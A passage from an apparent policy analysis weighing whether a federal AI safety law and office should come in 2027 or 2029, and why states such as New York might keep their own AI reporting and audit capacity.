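| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | A statute, which later presidents can't cancel | At first mostly executive orders, unless Congress had already acted |
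| Who would build the office | Trump's appointees | The new president's appointees |
| New York's summaries | 6 at the start and 18 by the end of the year | 42 on the first day |
| Illinois audits | None | Probably a first round |
| Early leavers from the AI Safety Institute | Some still eligible for reinstatement | Fewer eligible |

The 2027 route offers stronger authority, but it needs Trump's signature or a veto override, and the officials who receive that authority may not want to use it. If Trump signed, his Commerce Secretary would choose the Under Secretary and could write undemanding rules. The federal reporting system would open around the end of 2027, when New York would have less than a year of experience to pass on.

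By 2029, staff in the state offices would know much more, having read two years of filings and perhaps taken a developer to court. A sympathetic president could appoint them as quickly as Roosevelt appointed Harry Hopkins. But nobody knows who will win in 2028 or what that president will think of AI regulation. If Congress still hadn't acted, the new administration would have to rely, as Biden did in 2023, on executive orders that a successor could cancel.

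Two years is also a long time in this field. Wiener told Entrevue that he wants to slow AI systems' self-improvement because it is moving so fast that people might not notice a catastrophe coming. If he is right, waiting until 2029 for experienced officials would be unwise.

The two dates are compatible. Congress could pass a federal minimum in 2027 that left state laws in force, and a later administration could properly staff the federal office enforcing it. Even if Trump's appointees did very little, the states would keep receiving reports and the next president could use the statute. A federal ceiling passed in 2027 would be much riskier, because the state offices could shrink while the federal office did little to replace them.

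### Why states might not want to give capacity up

State officials have seen how quickly a president can cancel federal AI rules. Congress has also canceled waivers for California's car standards. A governor who sent her best reviewers to Washington in 2029 might need them again in 2033 if a new president canceled federal rules again.

States also have self-interested reasons to keep this work. An attorney general who sues OpenAI gets national attention, and a legislature that gave up its law would lose influence over one of the country's richest industries. New York would also save little money by handing the work over, because it charges fees.

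Some state politicians would rather share the work with the federal government. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, wants it to handle catastrophic risks. But Broadband Breakfast reports that he also signed a June letter from state lawmakers opposing a three-year freeze on their AI laws. Politicians who want Washington to lead may still not trust it to set the only rules.

States could lend capacity to the federal government without giving it up permanently. New York could send copies of its files, lend a reviewer for two years while holding her job open, or accept a federal reporting rule while keeping its own law on the books. Any of these would let the state start again if the federal government changed course. Developers would face some duplication, but they would probably accept it more readily if the federal and state offices agreed on one form and one deadline.
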